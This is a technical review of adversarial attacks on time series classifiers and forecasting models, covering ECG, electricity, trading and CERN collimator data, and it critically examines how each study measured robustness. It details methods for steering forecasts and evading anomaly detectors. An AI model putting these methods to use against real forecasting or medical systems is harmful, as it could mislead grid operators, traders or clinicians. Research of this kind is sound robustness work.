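Changes to a series are also easier to see than changes to an image. Few people would notice one altered pixel in a photograph, but *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compares altering one point of a series to altering a whole line of an image. An FGSM perturbation jumps by $2\varepsilon$ wherever the gradient changes sign between neighbouring steps, which turns a smooth curve into a saw-tooth.

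The order of the values matters as well. A cardiologist would read a heartbeat the same way if it started a few steps later in the recording, but the $L_2$ distance between the two recordings may be large. The usual norms also ignore the order of the values in a perturbation, so shuffling them can turn a slow drift into a rapid jitter, which looks very different, without changing the perturbation's $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ size.

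### First results on the UCR archive

Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, ran FGSM and BIM on all 85 datasets then in the UCR archive. For each dataset they trained a ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers, and attacked the test series with a budget of 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for most series in the archive. FGSM lowered accuracy by 43.2 percentage points on average, and BIM by 56.9.

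Some of the datasets contain spectra, which are ordered by wavelength instead of time. On one that separates Spanish from French ham, BIM cut accuracy from 80% to 21%, well below the roughly 50% that guessing would give. On FordA, a dataset of engine noise with 500 measurements per series, BIM brought accuracy close to zero at larger budgets. FGSM, which takes a single step, stopped working at large budgets.

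The attacks had the least effect on short series and on simulated ones. The second hardest dataset to attack records Italian electricity demand and has 24 values per series. In the example that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues plotted, FGSM needed a budget of at least 0.3. Three of the six hardest datasets were simulated. Their designers made the classes look different, which may be why small changes could not turn one class into another.

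These exceptions show why one budget doesn't suit all datasets. A change of 0.1 may be trivial when the classes have different shapes, but it may be enough to erase the difference between classes that differ only by a small bump. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, found adversarial series that were further from the original, in $L_2$ distance, than series from two different classes were from each other. A perturbation that large may also have changed the true class, in which case the classifier's new answer is not a mistake. Results would be easier to compare if the budget were stated as a fraction of the distance to the nearest series of another class.

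Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also tested whether the perturbations transfer by giving the series altered for the ResNet to a fully convolutional network (FCN) trained on the same data. The FCN's accuracy fell by 38.2 points under FGSM and 42.8 under BIM. FGSM thus kept 88% of its effect on the ResNet and BIM kept 75%. BIM probably lost more because it fits its perturbation more closely to the network it attacks. Both networks stack convolutions with filters 8, 5 and 3 steps long and then average over time, so the test does not show how well perturbations transfer to a recurrent network.

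### Attacking a classifier that has no gradient

Before deep learning, a standard method was to give a new series the label of the most similar training series. The usual measure of similarity is dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches and compresses two series in time to match them up before comparing their values. It fills in a table of costs:

$$C_{i,j} = (x_i - z_j)^2 + \min\{ C_{i-1,j},\; C_{i,j-1},\; C_{i-1,j-1} \}$$

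The entry in the last corner of the DTW matrix is the total difference between matched points under the best alignment. The series 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and the same series with its spike one step later have an $L_2$ distance of 1.41 but a DTW distance of zero, because the alignment can match the two spikes.

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an attacker no useful gradient. A tiny change to the input almost never changes which training series is closest, so the derivative of the label is zero nearly everywhere. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) used the classifier to label series it had not been trained on, then trained a small convolutional network, the "student", to reproduce those labels. The student has smooth outputs, so an attacker can use its gradient instead. A perturbation that crosses the student's class boundary is likely to cross the original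 classifier's boundary too, where the two are close.

Karim and colleagues trained another network to generate the perturbations instead of running FGSM on the student. This generator receives a series and the student's gradient for a chosen target class, and returns an altered series. Its training loss has two parts: the mean squared change to the series, and a penalty that is small when the student ranks the target class first. A weight $\beta$ sets the balance between them, and they tried five values between 0.1 and 0.00001. Once trained, the generator needs one forward pass per series.

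They attacked the nearest-neighbour classifier and an FCN on 42 UCR datasets and reported successes on all of them, though the number of successes depended heavily on the target class. On one dataset, most of the attacks had no successes with the first target class, while with the second the attacks had between 1 and 37. In the white-box attack on the nearest-neighbour classifier, training the student on probabilities computed from the DTW distances instead of on labels alone made no significant difference to the number of successes.

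Karim and colleagues contradict themselves on whether black-box attacks fooled the FCN or the nearest-neighbour classifier more often. The sequel, Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, used the same method on 18 datasets with several measurements per time step. Its detailed results add up as follows:

| Attack | Successes over 18 datasets |
|---|---|
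| White-box, FCN | 3,018 |
| Black-box, nearest neighbour | 1,015 |
| White-box, nearest neighbour | 858 |
| Black-box, FCN | 245 |

Harford and colleagues conclude that the nearest-neighbour classifier is more robust than the FCN, but that holds only when the attacker can use the FCN's own gradient. When the attacks on both used a student model, the one on the nearest-neighbour classifier succeeded four times as often. Even this comparison is shaky, because the method doesn't fix how much an attack may change a series. On a dataset of pen trajectories, the mean squared change was 0.003 in the black-box attack on the FCN and 0.09 in the one on the nearest-neighbour classifier. Some datasets are also too small to support any conclusion. The one on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, has 15 test series, and the four attacks succeeded on two, none, one and one of them.

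### Electrocardiograms

A false electrocardiogram reading could lead to the wrong treatment, so medicine is a common motivation for this research. Karim and colleagues included several heart datasets, and their black-box attack on the FCN gave these results:

| Dataset | Successes | Mean squared change | Typical change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 4 | 0.138 | 0.37 |
| ECG5000 | 25 | 0.153 | 0.39 |
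| ECGFiveDays | 31 | 0.083 | 0.29 |
| CinCECGTorso | 54 | 0.049 | 0.22 |

The last column is the square root of the one before it and, for series with unit variance, is in standard deviations. The changes are two to four times the budget of 0.1 that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues allowed, and a cardiologist might well notice them.

The success counts are also low. The archive's ECG5000 test set has 4,500 heartbeats. If the attack covered half of them, as the paper's description of its method implies, 25 successes would be about 1%. This is weak evidence of danger, but it doesn't show that the classifier is safe, because the attacker saw only labels, aimed at a single target class, and worked through a student model that may have copied the classifier badly. In the multivariate experiments, the white-box attack on the same kind of network succeeded twelve times as often as the black-box one.

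### What counts as a small change

*Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025) argues that limiting the $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ norm of the perturbation is not enough to hide an attack on a time series, because people and automatic detectors often spot anomalies in time series more easily than in other data. Researchers have proposed several further constraints, which are not all consistent with one another.

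The first was smoothness. The smooth gradient method of 2022 adds a fused-lasso penalty, which grows with the jumps between neighbouring values of the perturbation:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, y) - \lambda \sum_t | \delta_{t+1} - \delta_t |$$

This removes the saw-tooth. It also lowers the success rate, according to *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024).

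Gu and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view, that people notice slow changes, such as a shift in level, but mistake fast oscillations for noise. Their attack concentrates on the shapelet, the short stretch of a series that best distinguishes its class, and perturbs the rest a tenth as strongly. It then splits the perturbation into frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, deletes the lowest ones, and scales up the rest to restore the original $L_2$ norm. The perturbations were about 17% smaller than those of earlier attacks, with comparable success rates.

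Which view is right probably depends on the series. Jitter would stand out on a smooth temperature curve but disappear in engine noise, where a slow drift might be easier to see. The 17% reduction can't show which view is right, because it is measured in the $L_2$ norm, which doesn't depend on the order of the time steps. A proper test would show clean and altered series to people who read such data professionally.

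Li and colleagues asked a different question: which frequencies the networks themselves are sensitive to. They started from an existing attack called SWAP, which aims at the class the model ranks second. The attack takes the model's output probabilities, swaps the top two, and searches for a perturbation that produces the swapped version. The runner-up is usually the easiest wrong answer to reach. They then added a penalty on the low-frequency part of the perturbation. Across the 128 datasets in the newer UCR archive, the success rates were as follows, with the mean $L_2$ size of the successful perturbations in brackets:

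| Classifier | PGD | Second-ranked class | Second-ranked class, high frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime (convolutional) | 65% (1.33) | 74% (1.06) | 74% (0.74) |
| LSTM-FCN (recurrent and convolutional) | 64% (1.37) | 73% (1.15) | 73% (0.65) |
| MACNN (convolutional with attention) | 51% (0.70) | 58% (0.83) | 59% (0.49) |
| ResNet18 (convolutional) | 87% (0.66) | 91% (0.50) | 91% (0.32) |
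| TS2Vec (self-supervised) | 51% (1.28) | 65% (1.36) | 65% (0.86) |

Targeting the second-ranked class raised the success rate for every model. Part of the gain may come from a weak baseline, since Li and colleagues describe PGD as choosing its target class at random, whereas the usual untargeted version moves away from the current class. Pushing the perturbations towards high frequencies hardly changed the success rate but made them smaller by about a third or more. They conclude that the networks rely more on local detail than on the overall shape of a series. An attacker may therefore face a trade-off on smooth data, where the high-frequency changes that fool the network with the smallest perturbations are also the easiest to see.

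Belkhouja and colleagues replaced the $L_2$ norm with the DTW distance, so that moving a feature slightly in time adds little to the distance. They prove that, for the same numerical limit, DTW allows every series that squared $L_2$ distance allows, and some others. DTW distance never exceeds squared $L_2$ distance, because DTW uses the alignment with the smallest total, and matching each step to the same step is one possible alignment.

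Searching this larger set is slow if the attack has to recompute the best alignment after every gradient step, because each computation fills a table of $T^2$ entries for a series of length $T$. Belkhouja and colleagues instead draw a random alignment and keep it fixed. The total distance along any alignment is at least the DTW distance, so a perturbation that stays within the limit along the random alignment also stays within it under DTW. Different random alignments lead to different adversarial series.

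Allowing a larger set of changes makes an attack look stronger, so success under DTW doesn't by itself show that the added perturbations are realistic. The right distance measure depends on what defines the classes. A little warping is harmless in a hand gesture, but the intervals between heartbeats can decide a diagnosis, and a warp with a DTW distance of zero could turn a regular rhythm into an irregular one. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) still lists attacks that respect smoothness and dependence over time as an important research challenge.

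### Recurrent classifiers compared with others

*GENADA* offers the most direct recent comparison of a recurrent classifier with its rivals. It tests an LSTM, the transformer PatchTST and the convolutional ResCNN on three UCR datasets with two classes each. The budget was 0.3 to 0.4, several times the usual one. Besides FGSM and an iterated FGSM with ten steps, the attacks include two versions of a learned generator, which works in one step or several. The numbers are the share of test series whose predicted label changed:

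| Dataset | Classifier | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Strongest of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 36% | 11% | 67% |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 38% | 67% | 67% |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 38% | 89% | 89% |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 53% | 82% | 82% |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 88% | 97% | 97% |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 6% | 99% | 99% |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 82% | 87% | 87% |
| Strawberry | PatchTST | 63% | 89% | 95% |
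| Strawberry | ResCNN | 23% | 97% | 97% |

The three models' robustness ranking depends on the attack. On Strawberry, the LSTM looks by far the most fragile and ResCNN the most robust under one-step FGSM, but the order reverses under the iterated attack. On GunPoint, the share of ResCNN's labels that change rises from 6% under FGSM to 99% under the iterated attack.

The iterated attack fooled the LSTM least on all three datasets, but its 11% success rate on PowerCons is not reliable evidence of robustness. There, a single step succeeded three times as often as ten steps, which suggests gradient masking, and the learned generator reached 67%, the same as the best attack on PatchTST. Under the strongest attack, the LSTM was still more robust than the other two classifiers on GunPoint and Strawberry, but at these perturbation budgets the attack changed every classifier's prediction on at least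 two thirds of the series. The test sets have only 150 to 370 series, so each figure has a margin of error of several percentage points.

The results of Li and colleagues, which cover far more datasets, show no clear effect of recurrence. LSTM-FCN, which runs an LSTM alongside a convolutional network, was about as easy to fool as the purely convolutional InceptionTime. The convolutional models differed much more among themselves, ranging from 51% to 87% under PGD. However, a hybrid is a poor test of recurrence because an attacker can exploit its convolutional half. So far, there is little evidence that recurrent classifiers are inherently more or less robust than the alternatives.

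Self-supervised models learn to represent series without labels, after which a simple classifier is trained on the representations. Kroll (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, attacked three of them on 128 UCR datasets with a budget of 0.1, running each combination once. Besides the gradient attacks, Kroll used transfer attacks and an evolutionary search, which needs no gradient and looks for one perturbation to add to every series in a dataset. The average drops in accuracy, relative to clean accuracy, were as follows:

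| Attack | TS2Vec | TS-TCC | Series2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 7.4% | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| BIM | 7.4% | 8.6% | 21.3% |
| PGD | 7.3% | 20.1% | 27.7% |
| Strongest transfer attack | 8.0% | 20.7% | 14.9% |
| Evolutionary search | 6.9% | 10.6% | 29.1% |

Kroll concludes that TS2Vec is the most robust and credits its training, which compares representations of the same moment at several time scales. Weak attacks could also explain the result. Iterating the attack against TS2Vec brought no gain, and perturbations computed on other models worked as well as those computed on TS2Vec itself. Both results suggest that the gradient was of little use. Li and colleagues attacked TS2Vec with PGD and succeeded 51% of the time, or 65% when they targeted the second-ranked class. The two studies use different measures and set-ups, but such a wide gap between their results is hard to explain if the attacks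 were equally strong.

The other two models show similar signs. BIM did less damage to TS-TCC than FGSM did, and Kroll suspects masked gradients. On Series2Vec, the evolutionary search did more damage than PGD, even though it had to use the same perturbation for every series. PGD could choose a separate perturbation for each series within the same budget, so it would have done at least as much damage if it had found the worst case. All three models are probably less robust than they appear in the table.

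Averages also hide large differences between datasets. On the Italian electricity data, PGD left TS2Vec's accuracy at 95%. On a dataset of chlorine concentrations in water, where the classes look very similar, it cut accuracy from 75% to 43%.

### Attacks that skip the preprocessing

The opposite mistake is to count attacks that could never happen. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, studied a convolutional classifier at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. The classifier uses data from two radiation monitors, recorded while a crystal rotates, to help operators align crystals that steer stray particles away from the beam. Before each window of data reaches the network, the software rescales each channel to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then pads the window with zeros on the left to a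 fixed length.

Standard attack libraries perturb the network's input, which here is the data after this preprocessing. An attack can change the filler zeros or produce a window whose mean is no longer 0, and no sensor reading could lead to such an input. Fink and colleagues built the preprocessing into the model, so that gradients pass through it and the attack perturbs the raw signal. To keep the perturbation plausible, they built it from a part shared by both monitors, limited to 0.10 standard deviations, and a separate part for each monitor, limited to 0.02. They based these limits on the noise in real recordings.

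Without an attack, the classifier was 93.9% accurate on 296 test windows. Only 9.5% of windows withstood the naive PGD attack by the attack's own measure. When Fink and colleagues ran the adversarial windows through the real pipeline, most were impossible or had lost their effect, and the figure rose to 76.7%. For the attack that respected the preprocessing and the noise model, the figure was 79.4% both by the attack's own measure and in the pipeline.

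Even this carefully measured figure depends on the software library and the attack's budget. The same attack with the same settings gave 79.4% in one library and 83.8% in another, a difference of 13 windows. Doubling the budget lowered the figure to 39.2%.

The operators watch the classifier's output as the window slides along the scan, so a single wrong answer might do no harm. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so a perturbation has to work for all of them at once. On one recorded scan, Fink and colleagues found a perturbation that changed the answer from "aligned" to a less useful crystal position over a run of adjacent windows, and the predicted probabilities changed smoothly throughout.

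## Attacks on forecasting models

An attack on a forecasting model can be more or less successful, depending on the size and direction of the error it causes. Whether raising a demand forecast from 100 to 103 megawatts does harm depends on how the grid operator uses the forecast.

### Pushing a forecast up, down or to a target

For a forecast of $H$ future values, the usual loss is the mean squared error:

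$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} (\hat{y}_h - y_h)^2$$

When the model forecasts a single value, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the input is $2(\hat{y} - y)\,\nabla_x \hat{y}$. FGSM uses only the signs of this gradient. If the clean forecast is too high, it adds $\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \hat{y})$ to the input, which raises the forecast further. If the forecast is too low, it subtracts the same term, which lowers the forecast further. The true value therefore only determines which of these two perturbations is used. Attacks that use the absolute error or a fixed target choose between the same two.

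An attacker who doesn't know the future can maximise or minimise the forecast, which also avoids the zero gradient that squared error has at the clean forecast. To increase the error, the attacker has to guess whether to raise or lower the forecast for each input. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) describes a 2024 attack on wind-power forecasts in which Jiao and co-authors trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier, to make that guess.

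With several future values, the attacker can choose a whole target series. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, built targets by altering the model's own clean forecast:

$$y'_\tau = a\,\hat{y}_\tau + c(\tau)$$

Setting $a = 2$ doubles the forecast, and $a = -1$ reverses its sign. A $c(\tau)$ that grows steadily adds a drift, while one that is nonzero at only a few steps shifts the forecast only at those steps. An attacker can set these targets without knowing the future values of the series.

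### Measuring the damage

The most common score for an attack is the percentage by which it raises the forecast error above its clean level. This percentage depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Suppose a model's clean errors are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, and an attack moves every forecast by $0.2\sigma$. If the attacker knows whether each forecast is too high or too low and pushes it further from the truth, the root mean squared error (RMSE) rises by 17%. If the attacker always pushes forecasts upwards, the RMSE rises by only 2%, because about half of the forecasts were too low and most of those become more accurate.

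Random noise raises the error even less. For a linear forecaster with 100 equally weighted inputs, noise that matches the attack's size at every input but has random signs typically moves the forecast a tenth as far as the attack does, and raises the RMSE by 0.02%. Comparing an attack with noise of the same size shows how much of the damage comes from the attacker's choice of direction. Most of the studies below don't show this, because they compare attacks only with the clean error and with other attacks. An attacker who wants a forecast to be too high, for example to drive up a price, may not care about the average error, so the shift in the forecast is then the better measure.

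### Image attacks on forecasters, 2020 to 2023

Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, were among the first to apply FGSM and BIM to forecasters with several input series. They trained a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and a GRU on two tasks. One was to predict a household's electricity use for the next hour from seven variables, such as voltage and current, over the previous 14 hours. The other was to predict Google's next opening share price from 60 days of prices and trading volumes. With a budget of 0.2, the RMSE rose by these amounts:

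| Model | Electricity, FGSM | Electricity, BIM | Share price, FGSM | Share price, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 19.9% | 25.9% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| LSTM | 12.3% | 22.9% | 12.9% | 27.2% |
| GRU | 11.0% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 28.9% |

By the calculation above, a 25% increase corresponds to moving each forecast by about $0.3\sigma$ in the harmful direction. Some forecasts moved much further. BIM cut one of the CNN's electricity forecasts from 2.10 to 0.37 kilowatts and raised another from 4.51 to 6.94. However, the attack had a sizeable budget of 0.2, which is a fifth of the whole range if the data were scaled from 0 to 1, as the normalised prices suggest.

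The CNN was the most fragile in every column, but FGSM probably understates how fragile the two recurrent models are. Perturbations that Mode and Hoque computed on the CNN with FGSM raised the LSTM's share-price error by 16.9%, whereas those computed on the LSTM itself raised it by only 12.9%. For the GRU, the figures were 16.2% and 13.1%. It is a warning sign of a weak attack when transferred perturbations do more damage than white-box ones. With BIM, the transferred perturbations were weaker than the white-box ones, but still had more than 80% of their effect on both recurrent models.

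In 2022, Wu and co-authors modified this approach in two ways. Their first method, according to Su and colleagues, is FGSM with the absolute error in place of the squared error. The change makes no difference when the model forecasts a single value. When it forecasts several steps, the squared error concentrates the attack on the steps where the forecast is already worst, while the absolute error weights all steps equally. Their second method does not assume that an attacker can alter every reading. It computes a candidate perturbation for the whole input, masks each time step in turn to measure its importance, and keeps the perturbation only at the most important steps.

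Chen and co-authors later extended this with nVITA, a black-box attack that alters only a few values. Each candidate attack is a short list of time steps, variables and amounts. An evolutionary search mutates and combines these lists and keeps the most damaging ones. This can take thousands of queries to the forecasting model, which an operator might notice, so Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, trained a small convolutional network on a collection of nVITA's perturbations. The network learns to predict which time steps to alter and by how much, and can then attack new inputs without querying the forecasting model again.

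Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, compared seven architectures, including two that combine convolutions with an LSTM. Each model received 23 values and predicted the next one. The table gives the RMSE before and after FGSM on three of their five forecasting datasets:

| Model | Temperature | Power consumption | Hurricane wind speed |
|---|---|---|---|
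| LSTM | 0.03 → 0.09 | 0.03 → 0.26 | 0.21 → 0.30 |
| Stacked LSTM | 0.03 → 0.10 | 0.03 → 0.22 | 0.22 → 0.32 |
| GRU | 0.01 → 0.09 | 0.02 → 0.28 | 0.19 → 0.39 |
| Plain RNN | 0.02 → 0.09 | 0.02 → 0.27 | 0.19 → 0.38 |
| CNN | 0.02 → 0.09 | 0.02 → 0.24 | 0.21 → 0.39 |
| CNN-LSTM | 0.04 → 0.07 | 0.03 → 0.24 | 0.43 → 0.60 |
| ConvLSTM | 0.02 → 0.09 | 0.02 → 0.28 | 0.19 → 0.36 |

Galib and Bashyal conclude that the GRU and the plain RNN are the most vulnerable. On the temperature data, whether the GRU looks worse than the LSTM depends on whether one compares the growth in error or the final error. The GRU's error grew ninefold and the LSTM's threefold, but both ended at 0.09. The GRU's error grew by a larger factor because the model was more accurate before the attack, and rounding to two decimals makes the ninefold figure very imprecise. The hurricane data are better evidence of a difference,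 since the LSTM and the GRU started with similar errors and ended at 0.30 and 0.39 respectively.

Even there the evidence is weak, because Galib and Bashyal tuned the attacks separately for each model, with budgets between 0.1 and 0.3. This tuning may also explain why FGSM appeared stronger than the iterated attacks. For the LSTM on power consumption, FGSM raised the error to 0.26, PGD to 0.18 and BIM to 0.09. For four of the seven models, the clean and attacked errors on wind speed are identical to those on temperature, which may be a copying error.

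### Forecasts that are probability distributions

DeepAR, an LSTM forecaster in Amazon's SageMaker toolkit, predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the next value instead of a single number. To look further ahead, it draws a random value from that distribution, takes it as the next input, and repeats. One run gives one possible future, and many runs give a distribution of futures. The attacker can aim at any statistic $\chi$ of that future, such as the price in ten days. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* states the problem, for a target $t$ and a budget $\eta$, as

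$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \eta} \; \left\| \, \mathbb{E}[\chi(Y) \mid x + \delta] - t \, \right\|^2$$

in the version from *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022). The expected value has no simple formula, because each step depends on the random draws before it. One estimates it by averaging over samples, but the distribution that the samples come from changes with $\delta$, so it isn't obvious how to take the gradient.

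Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, compared two solutions. The score-function estimator asks how a change in the input would alter the probability of each sampled future $y^l$, and weights the answer by the statistic:

$$\nabla_\delta \mathbb{E}[\chi] \approx \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \chi(y^l)\, \nabla_\delta \log q(y^l \mid x + \delta)$$

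where $q$ is the probability density and $L$ the number of samples. The reparametrisation estimator draws all the randomness in advance. It takes standard normal numbers $\xi_i$, holds them fixed, and writes each sampled value as

$$y_i = \mu(h_i) + \sigma(h_i)\, \xi_i$$

Each sampled future is then a differentiable function of the input, so backpropagation through time can pass through the LSTM and every value it feeds back as input.

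A one-step example shows why the second estimator works better. Suppose $y$ is normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and we want to estimate the gradient of its expected value with respect to the mean, which is 1. Reparametrisation gives exactly 1 for every sample. The score-function estimate for one sample is $y(y - 10)$, which is 1 on average but has a variance of 102. Even after averaging 100 samples, its standard deviation is about as large as the gradient. Subtracting 10 from the first factor would reduce the variance to 2, but the formula above does not include this correction.

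Reparametrisation is harder to apply when the model predicts a mixture of several distributions. It also gives a zero gradient for yes-or-no statistics, such as whether a price ever reaches a limit, because a tiny change in a sampled path almost never changes the answer. The score-function estimator still works for these statistics.

Dang-Nhu and colleagues tested the reparametrisation and score-function methods on share prices from the S&P 500 index, with 241 daily prices as input and ten as output. They measured each change relative to the price, so a perturbation of size 0.016 could be a 1.6% change to one price or a 0.16% change to each of 100 prices. They first tried to flip a model's advice to buy or sell. At a perturbation size of 0.1, reparametrisation succeeded in 16% more cases than the score function. They then attacked a strategy that buys the shares with the highest predicted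 returns and sells those with the lowest. A perturbation of size 0.016 was enough to turn the strategy's profit into a loss.

The trading result assumes an attacker with more knowledge and control than a real one would have. Dang-Nhu and colleagues set the target for each share by reversing its true future return around the average, but a real attacker could not know that return. They also let the attacker alter months of past prices while later prices stayed the same. A trader trying to manipulate the market can only influence the current price, and doing so may also change later prices.

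Their attack on electricity forecasts is more realistic in this respect, because it aimed to move the model's own forecast up or down by half. The model took 168 hourly values as input and predicted the next 24, and the attack targeted hour 18 of the forecast. With a perturbation of size 1.0, it lowered the forecast by at least 20% for 70% of the test inputs. If the size is relative here too, this perturbation is about 8% per hour when spread evenly over the week. The altered forecasts often stayed close to the originals for the first few hours before falling below them, so an operator who checked only those hours would have seen nothing wrong.

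### Matching a target in time and frequency

Most attacks treat the perturbation as a set of separate values and rely on a limit on its size to keep it hidden. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also penalises changes in the frequencies that make up the series. It builds on the Carlini–Wagner attack, an image attack that optimises the altered input directly instead of taking steps based on the sign of the gradient. For forecasting, the Carlini–Wagner loss is the size of the perturbation plus the squared distance between the forecast and the target series.

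Fre-CW adds a second loss. At every iteration, it applies a Fourier transform to the altered input, the clean input, the forecast and the target, and rescales the results. It then adds up two absolute differences, one between the two inputs and one between the forecast and the target. The first keeps the input's rhythms intact and the second reproduces the target's rhythms. A weight $\alpha$ balances this loss against the original one, and values between about 0.5 and 0.7 worked best. An optimiser takes up to 100 steps, each followed by clipping to a budget of 0.25. (One formula in the paper compares the attacked forecast with the clean forecast instead of the target, which would work against the attack. The step-by-step algorithm uses the target.)

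Feng and colleagues attacked the transformer PatchTST and the linear model DLinear on six datasets, predicting 96 steps ahead. The table gives PatchTST's mean absolute distance from the target on four of them, where lower means a more successful attack:

| Dataset | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Fre-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (transformer, hourly) | 0.420 | 0.359 | 0.357 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
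| ETTm1 (transformer, every 15 minutes) | 0.358 | 0.264 | 0.262 | 0.210 | 0.198 |
| Weather | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.086 |
| Electricity | 0.247 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.154 |

The frequency loss helped every time, though most of the gain over PGD on the last three datasets came from the Carlini–Wagner attack. The target was the true future raised by 10% of its size, which an attacker would not know. For a standardised series, this target is typically less than 0.1 from the truth, while the clean forecast on ETTm1 is about 0.36 from the target. Moving the forecast towards the target therefore mostly moves it towards the truth, so the successful attacks probably made many forecasts more accurate. The experiment shows that small input changes can steer a forecast, but a target built from the model's own forecast would be a better test of the danger.

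The results on DLinear give a reason to doubt that the frequency loss makes Fre-CW more effective. DLinear is linear, so the squared distance to the target is a convex function of the perturbation. Any local minimum is therefore also a global one, and a good optimiser will find the lowest value the budget allows. But Fre-CW reached a lower squared distance than the Carlini–Wagner attack on all six datasets. The Carlini–Wagner attack had evidently not found the minimum, perhaps because it also penalises the size of the perturbation or because it stopped too early. In an untargeted test on PatchTST, PGD and FGSM both did more damage than Fre-CW on ETTh1 but less on ETTh2.

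### One value for each moment

A forecasting model whose input is the last 96 hourly readings uses each reading in up to 96 overlapping windows. Standard attacks perturb each window separately, so they may raise Monday's noon reading in one window and lower it in the next. Someone tampering with a meter can't do that, because the reading has only one value. Su and colleagues required the perturbation at each time step to be the same in every window and limited it to 10% of the reading.

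On traffic data, FGSM raised the squared error of the convolutional model TimesNet by 86% when it could perturb each window separately. When Su and colleagues kept only one perturbation per time step, chosen at random from the windows that contain it, the increase fell to 3.8%.

Their own method optimises one perturbation for the whole series:

1. Add the current perturbation to the series and cut the result into windows.
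2. Run the model on every window and compute the gradient of its loss.
3. For each time step, add up the gradients from all the windows that contain it.
4. Combine this sum with those of earlier iterations, which steadies the direction.
5. Move each reading by 1% of its value in the direction of the sign, and clip the total change to 10%.

Ten iterations take about as much computation as in ordinary PGD, because each window still needs only one forward and one backward pass per iteration. The published formula scales the step by the reading itself, which would reverse the step for negative readings. Scaling by the absolute value avoids this.

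Su and colleagues tested four models, including the recurrent SegRNN, on electricity transformers, electricity consumption and road traffic. With one perturbation per time step, the squared error rose as follows:

| Dataset | Best of eight earlier attacks, average | New method, average | New method, SegRNN | New method, transferred between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 6.4% | 10.9% | 10.6% | 6.5% |
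| Electricity | 8.4% | 25.7% | 14.8% | 8.0% |
| Traffic | 3.1% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 2.1% |

The random choice between windows handicaps the earlier attacks, because the chosen values were never optimised together. A fairer comparison would average the gradients first. That would be nearly the same as running the new method for a single iteration. When Su and colleagues attacked SegRNN on the transformer data, a single iteration did almost as much damage as the full version, so most of the gain seems to come from adding up the gradients across windows. SegRNN was less affected than average on all three datasets, but one recurrent model is too few to draw a conclusion about recurrence.

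The new method still assumes that the attacker has the complete series. The gradient for Monday's noon reading includes losses from windows that end days later, and each loss compares a forecast with the true values that follow its window. The attacker would have to calculate the gradient before Monday noon, when none of this later data is available.

### Attacking a stream as it arrives

*INTARG*, published in April 2026, drops the assumption that the attacker has the whole series, and the assumption that the attacker perturbs every step. The forecaster is a small CNN that predicts the next minute's electricity use, and only a fixed-size buffer of recent data is available. At each step, the attack decides whether to act:

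- A second model predicts a range for the next value. The method calibrates these ranges on a quarter of the initial buffer, so that they contain the true value about as often as they should.
- The attack compares the width of the current range with the widths at recent steps.
- If the width is in roughly the top 10%, the attack perturbs the input with FGSM, BIM or a version of BIM with momentum. Otherwise it leaves the input alone.

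*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2024) tested non-selective FGSM and BIM attacks on LSTM forecasters. Compared with this non-selective approach at a similar attack rate, the selective attack produced up to 2.17 times the RMSE on one household's data and up to 2.42 times the RMSE on data from 25 houses in Texas. The selective attack was also harder to detect. With FGSM and a perturbation budget of 0.05 on the household data, a standard detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.165 for the selective attack and 0.369 for the non-selective one.

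*INTARG* attacks when the model's range is wide, which means that the model is uncertain, according to the paper's own description of the ranges. Yet the paper attributes the attack's success to striking when the model is most confident. The attacked steps are those where demand is hardest to predict, often at peaks, and the model would make large errors there anyway. *INTARG* computes the RMSE only over the attacked steps and does not report the clean error at the same steps.

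The results for different budgets suggest that this matters. For FGSM on the household data, the RMSE was:

| Budget | Selective attack | Non-selective attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.253 | 0.117 |
| 0.10 | 0.288 | 0.174 |
| 0.15 | 0.297 | 0.237 |

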